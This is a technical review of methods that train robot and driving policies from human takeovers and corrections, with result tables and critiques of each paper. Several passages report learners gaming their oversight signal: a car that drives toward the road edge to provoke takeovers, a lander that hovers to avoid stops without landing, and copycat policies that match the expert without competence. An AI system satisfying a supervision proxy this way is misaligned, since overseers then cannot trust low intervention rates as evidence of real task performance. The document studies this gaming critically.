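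| Method | Training steps | Share under human control | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 76% | 0.045 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 45,000 | 79% | 0.465 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 48% | 0.139 |
| PVP without the temporal-difference loss | 40,500 | 34% | 0.220 |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 40,000 | 32% | 0.755 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 37% | 0.857 |

TD3 alone, with access to the simulator's reward, reached 0.70 after a million steps and about 1,740 crashes. PVP crashed about 77 times during training.

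Without the temporal-difference loss, PVP's success fell from 0.857 to 0.220. This loss also credits the drift, but on this task its benefits clearly outweigh that harm. That is plausible for driving, because most of the log consists of ordinary driving between takeovers, and the critic learns nothing from it without this loss.

In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, PVP succeeded 73% of the time after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for Intervention Weighted Regression and 40% for HACO. Training and testing used the same town. Peng and colleagues also changed one part of PVP at a time:

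| Version of PVP in CARLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.73 |
| With the simulator's reward added | 0.47 |
| One buffer, not balanced | 0.33 |
| Learner's own steps discarded | 0.33 |
| CQL loss, without the squared terms | 0.27 |
| Randomised policy | 0.20 |

The last result concerns the supervisor as much as the algorithm. Reinforcement learning often adds randomness to a policy so that it explores, but this made the car jittery. People found it hard to watch and could not react when it suddenly swerved.

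In a user study, five students rated the methods out of 5. PVP got 4.8 for both complying with their intentions and performance, while Intervention Weighted Regression got 4.0 and 3.7. On stress, where a higher score means less stress, they scored similarly, at 4.7 and 4.5.

The gaps between methods are large, but they are based on few runs. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiments with human participants fewer times than those without, and they report no measure of spread for the competing takeover methods or the altered versions of PVP. They also report the best checkpoint of each run. Picking the highest of several noisy test scores inflates the results of every method, especially the erratic ones.

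### HACO's takeover cost

The score for HACO deserves particular caution. HACO is PVP's predecessor and comes from an overlapping team. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reported that it reached a success rate of 0.83 in MetaDrive after 30,000 steps, 8,316 of them under human control, with a supervisor who used a steering wheel. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO, it scored 0.355 with a wheel and 0 with a gamepad, while PVP scored 0.808 with a wheel and 0.920 with a gamepad.

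Peng and colleagues blame the way people use a gamepad. They push the stick to its limits, so many of the recorded actions are extreme, and HACO keeps raising the values of those actions because it has no squared terms to stop it. Its critic minimises

E[(y − Q(s, a))² + I · (Q(s, a_r) − Q(s, a_h))]

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and y is the discounted value of the next state plus a bonus for varied actions. This may well explain the gamepad result. It doesn't explain why the same method with the same kind of device scored 0.83 in one study and 0.355 in another. With one supervisor per run, differences between people could account for a good part of that.

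Unlike PVP, HACO charges the robot for takeovers. On the first step of each one, the cost is

C = 1 − (a_r · a_h) / (‖a_r‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. In MetaDrive an action has two parts, steering and acceleration. If the robot proposes (0.5, 0.5) and the human chooses (−0.5, 0.5), the cosine is 0 and the cost is 1. If both choose the same action, the cost is 0. The cosine ignores the size of an action, so the cost is also 0 when the robot brakes at 0.1 and the human brakes at full force. A second critic learns the expected total of future costs, and the policy maximises the first critic's value minus the second's.

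When Li and colleagues ran HACO without this cost, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. It had learned to make the human take over, which raised its values in training, but its success rate in testing was zero. We would expect the same failure from the +1 reward, though HACO labels values instead. They also tried a flat cost of 1 per takeover, and the car never left its starting point. They suspect this happened because some takeovers came late, when the car might already have been correcting itself, and the flat cost punished it anyway. The cosine cost is small in such cases because the two actions agree. Each experiment was run only once.

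PVP works without a takeover penalty, probably because its labels are bounded. The CARLA run with the CQL loss removed the bound and did badly, which supports this explanation, but Peng and colleagues do not say whether the car in that run also learned to provoke takeovers.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps HACO's losses and adds a cost for disturbing the traffic behind. A standard car-following model predicts how the robot's current action would change the speed of the cars behind it, and a third critic adds up the resulting costs. Success rose only from 0.83 to 0.85 in MetaDrive and from 0.35 to 0.38 in CARLA, with one experienced driver as supervisor. The disturbance rate was meant to improve most, but the paper gives it as 0.0023 in one table and 0.023 in another, compared with 0.038 for HACO. The training curves fit the larger figure. Huang and colleagues also reproduced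 both of HACO's failures, getting 2% success whether they removed the takeover cost or made it flat.

### Two robots in fifteen minutes

All of these results come from simulators. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, took PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps both of the critic's losses and adds behaviour cloning to the policy's. The policy minimises

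−E[Q(s, π(s))] − E[I · ln π(a_h | s)]

where π(s) is the action the policy chooses. The first term favours actions with a high value, and the second makes the human's action more likely wherever a human was in control.

PVP's labels set the critic's value for only two actions in each state, leaving its values for all other actions unconstrained. Suppose the human steers 10 degrees left, which is labelled 1, and the robot proposed going straight, which is labelled −1. If the critic extends the line between these points, steering 20 degrees left has a value of 3, and a policy trained to maximize value will turn as sharply as it can. Further takeovers would eventually correct this, but the extra cloning term keeps the policy near the human's action from the start.

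One task was to move along a corridor without hitting obstacles or people, using only camera images with depth. The other was to follow a walking person at a distance of about four metres. Each robot trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, which took less than 15 minutes in total, including about seven minutes of supervision. The researchers then ran 20 trials of each test.

| Test | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
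|---|---|---|
| Corridor: moving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Corridor: static obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Corridor: moving people | 90% | 45% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 100% | 60% |
| Following, wheeled robot: sudden stop | 85% | 45% |
| Following, legged robot: sharp turn | 100% | 0% |

In the training data, the person being followed never turned sharply. When the person turned and left the camera's view, the cloned policy turned the wrong way, while PVP4Real used the last few frames to infer where the person had gone.

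These results are impressive for so little data, but they can't show that the value labels were responsible. The cloned policy learned from complete human demonstrations, while PVP4Real learned from corrections in states its own policy had reached. HG-DAgger also has this advantage over cloning, but nobody ran HG-DAgger or plain PVP on the real robots. In MetaDrive, with a simulated expert and eight repetitions, PVP4Real needed less help than PVP.

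### Ranking the two actions

A method can also treat the two actions as a preference, without scoring either one. Language models are trained similarly, by making the preferred of two answers to a prompt more likely. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies this to takeovers. Its method, PPL, has no critic, so it can't spread value backwards from the takeover to the drift before it. Instead, it spreads the preference label forwards to states the robot would have reached if nobody had stepped in.

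Before the robot acts, PPL predicts where the robot would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its proposed action. The human supervisor sees this path on a screen and takes over for the next ten steps if the path leads to trouble. PPL then assumes the human's action would have been better than the robot's in each of the first L predicted states as well. With L = 4, one takeover decision produces four ranked pairs of actions in states the robot never visited.

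The policy π minimises

L(π) = −E_pairs[ln σ(β ln π(a_h | s̃) − β ln π(a_r | s̃))] − E_human[ln π(a_h | s)]

where s̃ is a predicted state, s is a state in which the human was in control, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the human's action becomes more likely relative to the robot's, and β controls how much that matters. The second term is behaviour cloning.

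Suppose the policy gives the human's action a probability of 0.2 in some predicted state and the robot's action 0.6. With β = 1, the first term is −ln σ(ln 0.2 − ln 0.6), which is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, the term falls to −ln 0.75, or 0.29. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the same swap lowers the term only from 0.75 to 0.64.

The weak point is the assumption that the human's action still fits. Both actions come from the state where the supervisor stepped in, and the right correction a second later may be different. A large L gives the robot more guidance about dangerous states, but more of it is wrong. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that expresses this trade-off:

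J(π_h) − J(π) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

J is the expected return, and ε measures how much worse the policy fits the pairs than the human's own policy does. δ_pref measures how much the recorded pairs differ from those the human and robot would have produced in the predicted states, and it grows with L. The mismatch between the states in the pairs and the states the learner visits is δ_dist, which shrinks as L grows. The bound is a weak guarantee because, with continuous actions, a single recorded pair per state makes δ_pref as large as it can be, and the full formula then allows a gap larger than the largest possible one. In MetaDrive, L = 4 worked best, and success fell when L was much larger.

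With human supervisors, PPL reached 76% success in MetaDrive after 10,000 steps and 12 minutes. In the same number of steps, PVP reached 46% and Intervention Weighted Regression 23%. PPL also did better than PVP on two simulated arm tasks with a trained expert as supervisor. It wiped a whiteboard clean in 80% of trials, compared with 58% for PVP, and put a ring over a peg in 51%, compared with 35%. The expert itself succeeded in only 60% of trials on the ring task.

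Cai and colleagues used a simulated expert in MetaDrive to find out which parts of the method mattered:

| Version of PPL | Success |
|---|---|
| Both losses | 0.81 |
| Cloning loss only | 0.42 |
| Cloning the human's action in the predicted states | 0.36 |
| Ranking loss only | 0.04 |

The second and third rows suggest why a ranking helps. Copying the human's action into the predicted states did slightly worse than ignoring those states, so the action was often not quite right there. But it was still better than the robot's action, and a ranking only requires that one action be better than the other.

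The last row shows the weakness of rankings. The loss falls whenever the human's action becomes more likely relative to the robot's, even if the policy moves most of its probability to a third action that nobody has tried. Cloning prevents this by training the policy to copy what people did. PPL therefore still depends on good corrections, and Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best one. They have tested PPL only in simulation.

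### From pairs to sets

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of rankings in general in *From Action Labels to Sets*, and name both PVP and PPL. They argue that ranking constrains the policy too little, because many policies satisfy the same comparison. They also consider copying too strict, because it treats an imperfect correction as an exact target. Their method, CLIC, uses each pair of actions to define a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to put its probability inside that set.

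*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, a later extension, explains that the size of the set scales with the distance between the robot's rejected action and the human's. Suppose, for illustration, that the set extends half that distance to either side of the human's action. If the robot proposes going straight and the human steers 10 degrees left, anything from 5 to 15 degrees left is acceptable. If the robot instead proposes 8 degrees left, the set shrinks to between 9 and 11 degrees. A correction therefore gives more precise guidance when the two actions are closer together. CLIC combines the sets from different corrections, so each new correction can rule out poor actions that earlier sets still allowed.

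The supervisor can therefore give only a direction, such as "further left", without showing how far. Methods that turn such advice into an exact target can go wrong as the robot improves, because a target slightly to the left of an old, bad action may be worse than what the robot does now. A set that covers everything in that direction can remain correct. Li and colleagues report that CLIC performs about as well as the best existing methods when corrections are accurate and is considerably more robust when they are noisy or incomplete. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) applies the idea to policies that generate chunks of actions.

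### Preferences without pairs

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that paired good and bad actions from the same situation are hard to collect for vision-language-action models, because a robot can't go back and try the other action. Their method, HAPO, doesn't need pairs. It marks the last ten steps before a takeover as undesirable and treats demonstrations, corrections and the robot's remaining steps as desirable.

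HAPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from the start of the round, using the score

r = ln π(a | o) − ln π_ref(a | o)

where o is what the robot observes and π_ref is the frozen copy. Training raises the score of desirable actions and lowers that of undesirable ones. The score passes through the function σ, which flattens out at both ends, so an action that already has a very high or very low score has little further effect.

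Many of these models also divide each movement into numbered bins and predict the bin as if it were a word. The probability of the right bin is then a poor measure of how far off the movement is, because a neighbouring bin counts as just as wrong as one at the other end of the range. HAPO corrects for this by decoding the predicted movement and measuring its distance from the recorded one. It gives a desirable step more weight if the model's prediction is still far from it, and an undesirable step more weight if the prediction is still close.

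Xia and colleagues first trained OpenVLA, a public model, on 300 demonstrations for four simulated tasks, then collected 50 supervised attempts per task. In the training that followed, half of each batch came from demonstrations, a quarter from corrections and a quarter from undesirable steps. They report that this improved the model more steadily than behaviour cloning or other preference methods did.

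HAPO doesn't use some of the information a takeover can record, such as the pairs of human and robot actions that Jiang and colleagues collect in shadow mode. It also returns to the fixed window, which in the ten-step log would label the good approach at transitions 0 and 1 as undesirable along with the drift.

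## Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

In a simulated lunar lander, a supervisor stops the attempt whenever the craft descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never going near the ground. RLIF's only reward is a −1 for each takeover. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground.

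RLIF uses takeovers as a proxy label for how well the robot did the task. The hovering lander satisfies this proxy by avoiding takeovers, but it lacks the competence the proxy was meant to indicate. Similarly, when HACO's car received a fixed penalty for every takeover, it never left its starting point.

Pronovost and colleagues study the simplest kind of takeover, an emergency stop, in which the supervisor halts the attempt without showing a correction. An earlier paper, *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), used emergency stops to reduce how much a learner had to explore, but that learner also received a task reward. Pronovost and colleagues remove the task reward, so the learner has to work out the task from the stops and what it already knew.

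### Policies as points in a solid

Their analysis describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This is its visitation distribution:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1. Let φ(s, a) be the takeover rule, the probability that the supervisor steps in when the learner takes action a in state s. The expected takeover rate, here the discounted share of steps on which the supervisor steps in, is

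I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

where the sum covers all states and actions. This is a weighted average, so it is linear in d. Suppose one policy has a takeover rate of 10% and another has 30%. Tossing a coin at the start of each attempt to choose between them gives a rate of 20%, and a visitation distribution halfway between the two.

Since one can mix any two policies like this, the set of achievable distributions has no dents or holes. With finitely many states and actions it is a polytope, a solid with flat sides, usually in a great many dimensions. The points where a linear function is lowest on such a solid form a face, which may be a corner, an edge or a whole side. The policies with the fewest takeovers therefore make up a face of the polytope. (A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, so for real learners this picture is an idealisation.)

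Suppose a learner chooses once between finishing the task, circling safely and crashing, and the supervisor takes over only if it crashes. The possible policies form a triangle with one corner for each option. The takeover rate is the probability of crashing, which is zero along the whole edge between "finish" and "circle". A learner trained only to avoid takeovers therefore gets the same reward for finishing as for circling.

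In longer tasks, avoiding takeovers also means avoiding some actions that don't draw a takeover themselves. A lander that cuts its engine high above the ground may be in no trouble yet, but if it can no longer slow down in time, a takeover has become unavoidable. Avoiding takeovers can therefore teach a robot to anticipate danger, but not which of the safe courses completes the task.

### How much the supervisor's choices reveal

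Pronovost and colleagues measure the informativeness of a takeover rule by how much the true task reward r* can differ between two policies on the face:

spread = max over d, d′ on the face of Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) · r*(s, a)

A rule is informative when the spread is small. If finishing is worth 1 and the other options 0, the spread in the triangle is 1, its maximum. The spread would fall to 0 if the supervisor also stopped the learner from circling, because only the "finish" corner would remain.

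The strictest supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy's. Only the best policy then avoids all takeovers, so avoiding them is the same as doing the task. A supervisor who stops only one bad action in one bad state lets nearly every policy avoid takeovers, including many useless ones. Both supervisors may be perfectly accurate, in the sense that they never interrupt a good action, but the second lets much more bad behaviour pass.

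Luo and colleagues got their good results with a value-gap supervisor that was close to the informative extreme. But if such a supervisor tolerates a loss of B on every action, a policy can lose B at each step without ever causing a takeover. With a discount of γ, its total shortfall can reach B/(1 − γ), or 100B when γ is 0.99. For example, on a task with a single reward at the end, each sideways step may delay success by only a step or two. A supervisor who judges each action on the assumption that the robot will behave well afterwards may never take over, even if the robot keeps stepping sideways.

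### Choosing among policies that avoid takeovers

A learning algorithm still has to end up with some policy on the face. RLIF uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness. Entropy is a measure of randomness, highest when a policy gives every action the same probability. Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method Pronovost and colleagues propose, replaces the bonus with a penalty for departing from a prior policy π₀, which usually comes from behaviour cloning. It minimises

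I(d) + ω · E[KL(π ‖ π₀)], where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a | s) · ln(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

The KL term is zero if the two policies match and grows as the new one favours actions that were unlikely under the prior. The weight ω sets how much this term counts relative to takeovers.

As ω approaches zero, avoiding takeovers takes priority, and the extra term only decides between policies that are tied for best at avoiding them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if some policy avoids takeovers entirely, the result is the same as removing every action that leads to a takeover and then running maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the reward ln π₀(a | s). This is because the KL term equals the average of −ln π₀ minus the policy's entropy, so minimizing it maximizes the average of ln π₀ plus the entropy.

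RLIF's entropy bonus corresponds to a uniform prior π₀ over actions, so ln π₀ is constant and can't favour one action over another. Among the policies that avoid takeovers, RLIF therefore behaves as if the task reward were zero and maximises only entropy.

In the triangle, suppose the prior finishes with probability 0.6, circles with 0.3 and crashes with 0.1. RIFT's objective has an exact solution for a single choice:

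π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Only crashing has φ = 1, so RIFT lowers the probability of crashing and rescales the other two so that all three sum to 1. The entropy-based solution is the same formula without π₀. The table gives the results for finish, circle and crash, in that order.

| Weight ω | Staying close to the prior | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
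| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.33, 0.01 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| approaching 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Both methods eventually eliminate crashes. But the entropy-based learner finishes half the time, less often than the prior did before any training, because it loses the prior's preference for finishing. At ω = 1 it crashes 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the prior. Pronovost and colleagues show that too large an entropy bonus can cause such an increase in general, whereas a penalty centred on the prior never raises the expected takeover rate, and lowers it unless the prior already has the fewest takeovers possible.

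The entropy bonus favours actions that leave more safe options open later, which an example with only one choice doesn't show. Suppose the learner has three safe manoeuvres to choose from after circling, but can only stay put after finishing. Without discounting, maximum entropy makes every safe sequence of actions equally likely. Three of the four sequences begin with circling, so the learner finishes only a quarter of the time. This may partly explain why the RLIF lander stays in the air, since the supervisor tolerates only slow descents close to the ground but allows almost anything higher up.

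RIFT does not have this bias. In a deterministic task without discounting, as ω goes to zero, RIFT's policy approaches the prior with every attempt that would have caused a takeover removed. The remaining attempts keep their relative frequencies. If the prior never causes a takeover after circling, the extra manoeuvres make no difference and RIFT still finishes the task two thirds of the time.

### What the prior has to supply

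If the prior's preference is reversed, so that it finishes with probability 0.3 and circles with 0.6, RIFT finishes a third of the time and circles two thirds. The entropy-based method still finishes half the time, so staying close to the prior is now the worse choice. RIFT finishes slightly more often than its prior, 0.33 compared with 0.3, only because the crashes are gone. The ratio between finishing and circling is unchanged because no takeover distinguished the two.

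A better rule for choosing from the face would not solve this in general. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains at least two different visitation distributions, then for any method that picks one of them, there is a task reward under which another would have been better. For example, circling would be the right choice for a drone on patrol, but the supervisor's stops would look the same. Information about the task therefore has to come from something other than the stops, and RIFT gets it from the prior.

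They also bound how much task reward is lost if ln π₀ only approximates the true reward. If the two differ by at most ε for every action on the face, the loss is at most 2ε + ln |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound is too loose to be much use. With three options, ln |A| is 1.10, so even if the two matched perfectly, the bound would allow a loss larger than the difference between finishing and circling.

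RIFT is guaranteed to do no worse than its prior at avoiding takeovers, but not at the task. Suppose a nervous supervisor stops half of the attempts to finish, as well as every crash. The takeover rate is 0.40 under the original prior. RIFT with ω = 1 lowers it to 0.31, but the learner tries to finish only 52% of the time instead of 60%. As ω approaches zero, the learner stops trying to finish, because circling is the only option that never draws a takeover. A larger ω reduces this effect but allows more crashes.

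### Tests on three simulated tasks

RIFT labels its data as RLIF does, with −1 for a stop and 0 for every other transition. But its critic Q has to learn only how the policy should differ from the prior:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / ω)

Where the critic expects no takeovers from any action, the robot behaves as the prior would.

Pronovost and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Half Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The simulated supervisor stopped any action whose value was more than B below that of the best action. On Lunar Lander, B was 1 for highly informative stops, 3 for moderately informative ones and 5 for the least informative. The researchers then measured performance without the supervisor.

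On the lander, staying close to the prior improved success at every level of stop informativeness, with the largest gain when the stops were least informative. On Half Cheetah, RIFT earned more reward than either the prior or RLIF. On Bipedal Walker, RIFT improved on the prior even where RLIF's results suggested that the stops carried very little information. The best value of ω rose as the stops became less informative, but any value within about a factor of ten of the best worked nearly as well.

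RIFT's steady improvement is a more telling result than the comparison with RLIF. RLIF's decline from high to low information is partly built into the test, because the researchers chose the values of B for the lander by looking at how well RLIF did with them. Their RLIF also got no corrections, because an emergency stop ends the attempt, whereas in the original experiments an expert could steer the robot for a few steps.

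The version of RIFT that the researchers tested also differs from the theory. With continuous actions, using the prior's log-probabilities made training unstable. On Half Cheetah, the policy could collapse even with no takeover penalty, when it only had to keep behaving like the prior. The researchers therefore penalised the squared distance between the learner's action and the prior's preferred action. This discards some of the information in the prior. If the prior sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the penalty favours only one side.

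### Stops with a known meaning

When a supervisor intervenes based on a learned value function, it is hard to tell which kind of behaviour it objects to. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also wrote explicit rules for the lander. They plotted the flights of an expert policy, found regions it never entered, such as fast descents at low altitude, and stopped the learner whenever it entered one. Other rules covered horizontal motion, and one combined all the criteria.

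RLIF and RIFT both learned to avoid the stops. RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, and its behaviour varied considerably between runs, as expected if the objective does not favour one safe policy over another. RIFT flew to the landing area and generally landed. Its failures under the horizontal rules were crashes into the ground, which those rules did not forbid. The takeovers gave it no information about descending too fast, and the prior was evidently not good enough to make up for that.

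In a harder version, the forbidden region partly or completely overlapped with the expert's own descent speeds, so the supervisor would have stopped the expert too. RIFT still landed, but it came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior and sometimes circled back to try again after a miss. The nervous supervisor in the triangle had a much worse effect because the learner there had only one way to finish, while the lander could find a slower way to land without being stopped.

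How the training code handles the end of an attempt turned out to matter as well. It seems natural to treat an emergency stop as the end of everything, so that the critic's target for that transition is −1. Pronovost and colleagues instead use

target = −1 + γV(s′)

as if the attempt had gone on from the next state s′. If the critic expects a value of 5 from there and γ is 0.99, the target is 3.95. Treating the stop as final would put it at −1, so the real penalty would be about 6 and not 1. In one experiment they removed the −1 altogether but still treated stops as final. The learner should then have kept behaving like the prior. It learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. A takeover penalty can therefore enter training without anyone having chosen its size.

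### Priors that did not help

Pronovost and colleagues also looked for cases where RIFT fails. In the most instructive one, they trained the prior from scratch by reinforcement learning, with takeovers as the only reward, instead of cloning it. This prior succeeded about half the time, roughly as often as the cloned prior in the main lander experiment, but RIFT with this prior did no better than RLIF.

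The two priors had similar scores but contained different information. The cloned policy had learned something about landing from demonstrations, and the stops could then remove its mistakes. The constructed policy contained only what had already been learned from the stops. It corresponds to the entropy-based result in the triangle, which finishes and circles equally often and never crashes. RIFT would return that policy unchanged, because there are no crashes left to remove. A prior's success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether RIFT will help.

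Two other failures were easier to predict. When the prior was randomly initialised, RIFT did worse than a learner with no penalty for departing from the prior, because the penalty kept its policy close to an untrained one. The policy hardly moved from the prior when ω was set to 100.

### Supervisors who miss things or stop too often

The theory assumes that some policy avoids takeovers entirely and that the supervisor reacts only to the current state and action. Pronovost and colleagues broke both assumptions. In some runs the supervisor reacted late, and in others it missed bad actions or stopped good ones. The table gives success rates from the runs with errors.

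| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Misses 90% of bad steps | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of bad steps | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Wrongly stops 90% of good attempts | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good attempts | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RLIF's results varied so much that the smaller differences in its column mean little. Missed bad steps barely affect RIFT, because they only lower the average penalty. If a supervisor misses 90% of bad steps, the average penalty is 0.1 instead of 1, and in the limit of small ω even a small penalty rules out an action.

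False alarms do more damage because they end the attempt, so the learner rarely sees the later stages of the task. The rates in the table are per attempt. For an attempt of 200 steps, a 90% chance of a false alarm corresponds to about 1% per step.

Real supervisors' errors are probably less random than the simulated ones and more harmful to learning. The simulated misses are independent from one step to the next, so a supervisor who misses nine steps in ten still has an 88% chance of stopping a lander that stays in the forbidden region for 20 steps, whereas a person who looks away misses all 20. The simulated false alarms also fall on good actions at random, which gives the learner no reason to avoid any particular one. A person's false alarms are more likely to cluster around manoeuvres that look dangerous, such as coming in to land, and then they push the learner towards circling, as the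 nervous supervisor's stops do.

Slow human reactions may do less harm here than in methods that copy corrections, because the critic can propagate a late penalty back to the mistake, as it does in RLIF.

### People, and robots that also have a task reward

The supervisors in these experiments were all simulated and could only stop the attempt. People who also steer give the learner more information, because a correction can show how to finish the task. RIFT would make little use of that information, though. Pronovost and colleagues suggest storing any corrections as additional transitions without a takeover, which gives them the same label of 0 as circling.

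The number of attempts may be a bigger obstacle. On Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker, the researchers left the policy unchanged for the first 400,000 steps while the critic learned. PVP's entire training in MetaDrive, which a person had to watch throughout, took a tenth as many steps.

People might also be less willing than the simulated supervisor to let a robot circle. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants took over when progress stalled. If supervisors reliably did this, circling would lead to takeovers, and avoiding takeovers would be better evidence that the robot was doing the task. But this depends on the supervisor's instructions, because someone told to step in only for safety has no reason to interrupt a harmless robot.

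The incentive to do nothing remains even when the learner also receives a task reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied the size of a takeover penalty on Half Cheetah, with an automatic safety rule acting as the supervisor. As the penalty grew, the trained policy became safer but earned less task reward.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, worry about the same effect on a real robot hand with 16 joints. Their system learns to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step. They argue that subtracting this prediction from the reward could make the robot too cautious, so that it avoids even harmless movements through free space, though they did not test this. They keep the prediction out of the critic and use it only when they update the policy, through the term

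predicted reward − α_d · P(attempt ends) − α_i · P(takeover) − α_u · uncertainty

with α_i = 0.4, while a certain success adds 10. They describe this as leaving the task's best policy unchanged. That is true of the reward, but the policy still trains on a sum that includes the takeover term, so it can settle on a different behaviour as long as α_i is above zero. The effect is more contained than a penalty in the reward would be, because the term looks only one step ahead and its errors do not spread through the critic.

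In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the operator took over only if the robot's hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object. A hand that hovered in the middle of the workspace would have drawn no takeovers, so a low takeover rate alone would have been weak evidence of skill. The researchers therefore also tested each policy with the takeover pedal switched off. At the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the predictive model. In the tests, the robot opened the drawer in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for the other method. Success was higher on the other four tasks as well, so the robot was not avoiding takeovers by giving up. The study had only one operator, who knew which method was running, and one training run for each method and task.

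These results don't isolate the effect of the takeover prediction, because the full system also used its model to train the critic. Yin and colleagues ran a version with α_i set to zero on two tasks, but they compared it with the full system by how quickly takeovers disappeared. A term that penalises predicted takeovers could make them disappear faster even if it didn't make the robot better at the task.

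## Matching the expert without doing the task well

A robot can also satisfy its labels by acting like the expert and still be bad at the task. Behaviour cloning, PVP's value of +1 and PPL's ranking all reward a robot for acting like the person who made the corrections, as a proxy for competence. Superficial agreement is behaviour that satisfies such a proxy without competence at the task. A robot can do this by matching the expert's actions or, like the lander that stays away from the ground, by avoiding takeovers.

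A robot can match the expert without doing the task well for at least four reasons. The robot may choose the expert's action because of the wrong cue. The supervisor may object to anything unfamiliar, harmful or not. The expert may be wrong, or the supervisor may be unable to see the failure. Each problem needs a different remedy, but the log often looks the same in all four cases.

### The right action from the wrong cue

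*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the windshield and dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, it brakes only if the car is already braking, because the light is off until then. With the dashboard masked, the network has less information but drives better, because it has to base its braking on what is ahead, such as a pedestrian.

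The problem also appears without an artificial cue. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two policies with the same architecture, one of which also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
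| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse on every measure, although the numbers of interventions and collisions varied a lot between runs. De Haan and colleagues got a similar result in Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the screen. The policy then had a lower error on held-out expert play but also a lower score in the game.

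Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that the misleading cue is often the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver brakes for 60 steps at a red light and then accelerates for 40. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver on 98 of the 99 steps after the first. When the policy drives alone, it repeats its own previous action, so it keeps braking after the light turns green.

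To detect such copycats, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions, without showing it the state. A policy that copies its own past actions should be easier to predict than the expert. The policies were easier to predict on all six simulated bodies tested, and on a hopping leg the prediction error was eight times lower than for the expert. More predictable policies tended to earn less reward. In some trials, a simulated running body never started to move.

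Later work found that this depends on the kind of policy. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the test and confirmed that policies trained by ordinary regression copy their past actions too much. But the actions of diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action, were 10 to 100 times less dependent on the past than the expert's. Training these policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones roughly tripled their success with long histories. *BPP* (2026) notes that policies can also rely on irrelevant patterns over time even when they receive no record of past actions.

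In the clearest example on a real robot, a model followed a cue in the scene instead of its instructions. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained vision-language-action models to put a cup on the left or the right, as instructed. In the demonstrations, the cup that went left was always purple, with a blue towel in the background, and the cup that went right was green, with no towel. One model succeeded in every trial with these pairings. When the researchers swapped the pairings, it failed every trial, always going to the side that the cup and towel had indicated in the demonstrations. A second model, trained on the same demonstrations, still succeeded in 47.5% of the swapped trials, so the data alone did not determine the failure.

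Gerigk and colleagues then added a second network that predicted the task from the image features, and trained the features to make that prediction fail. This made the instruction the more reliable indicator of the task, and success with swapped cues rose to 100% and 92.5%. They trained each model only once, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

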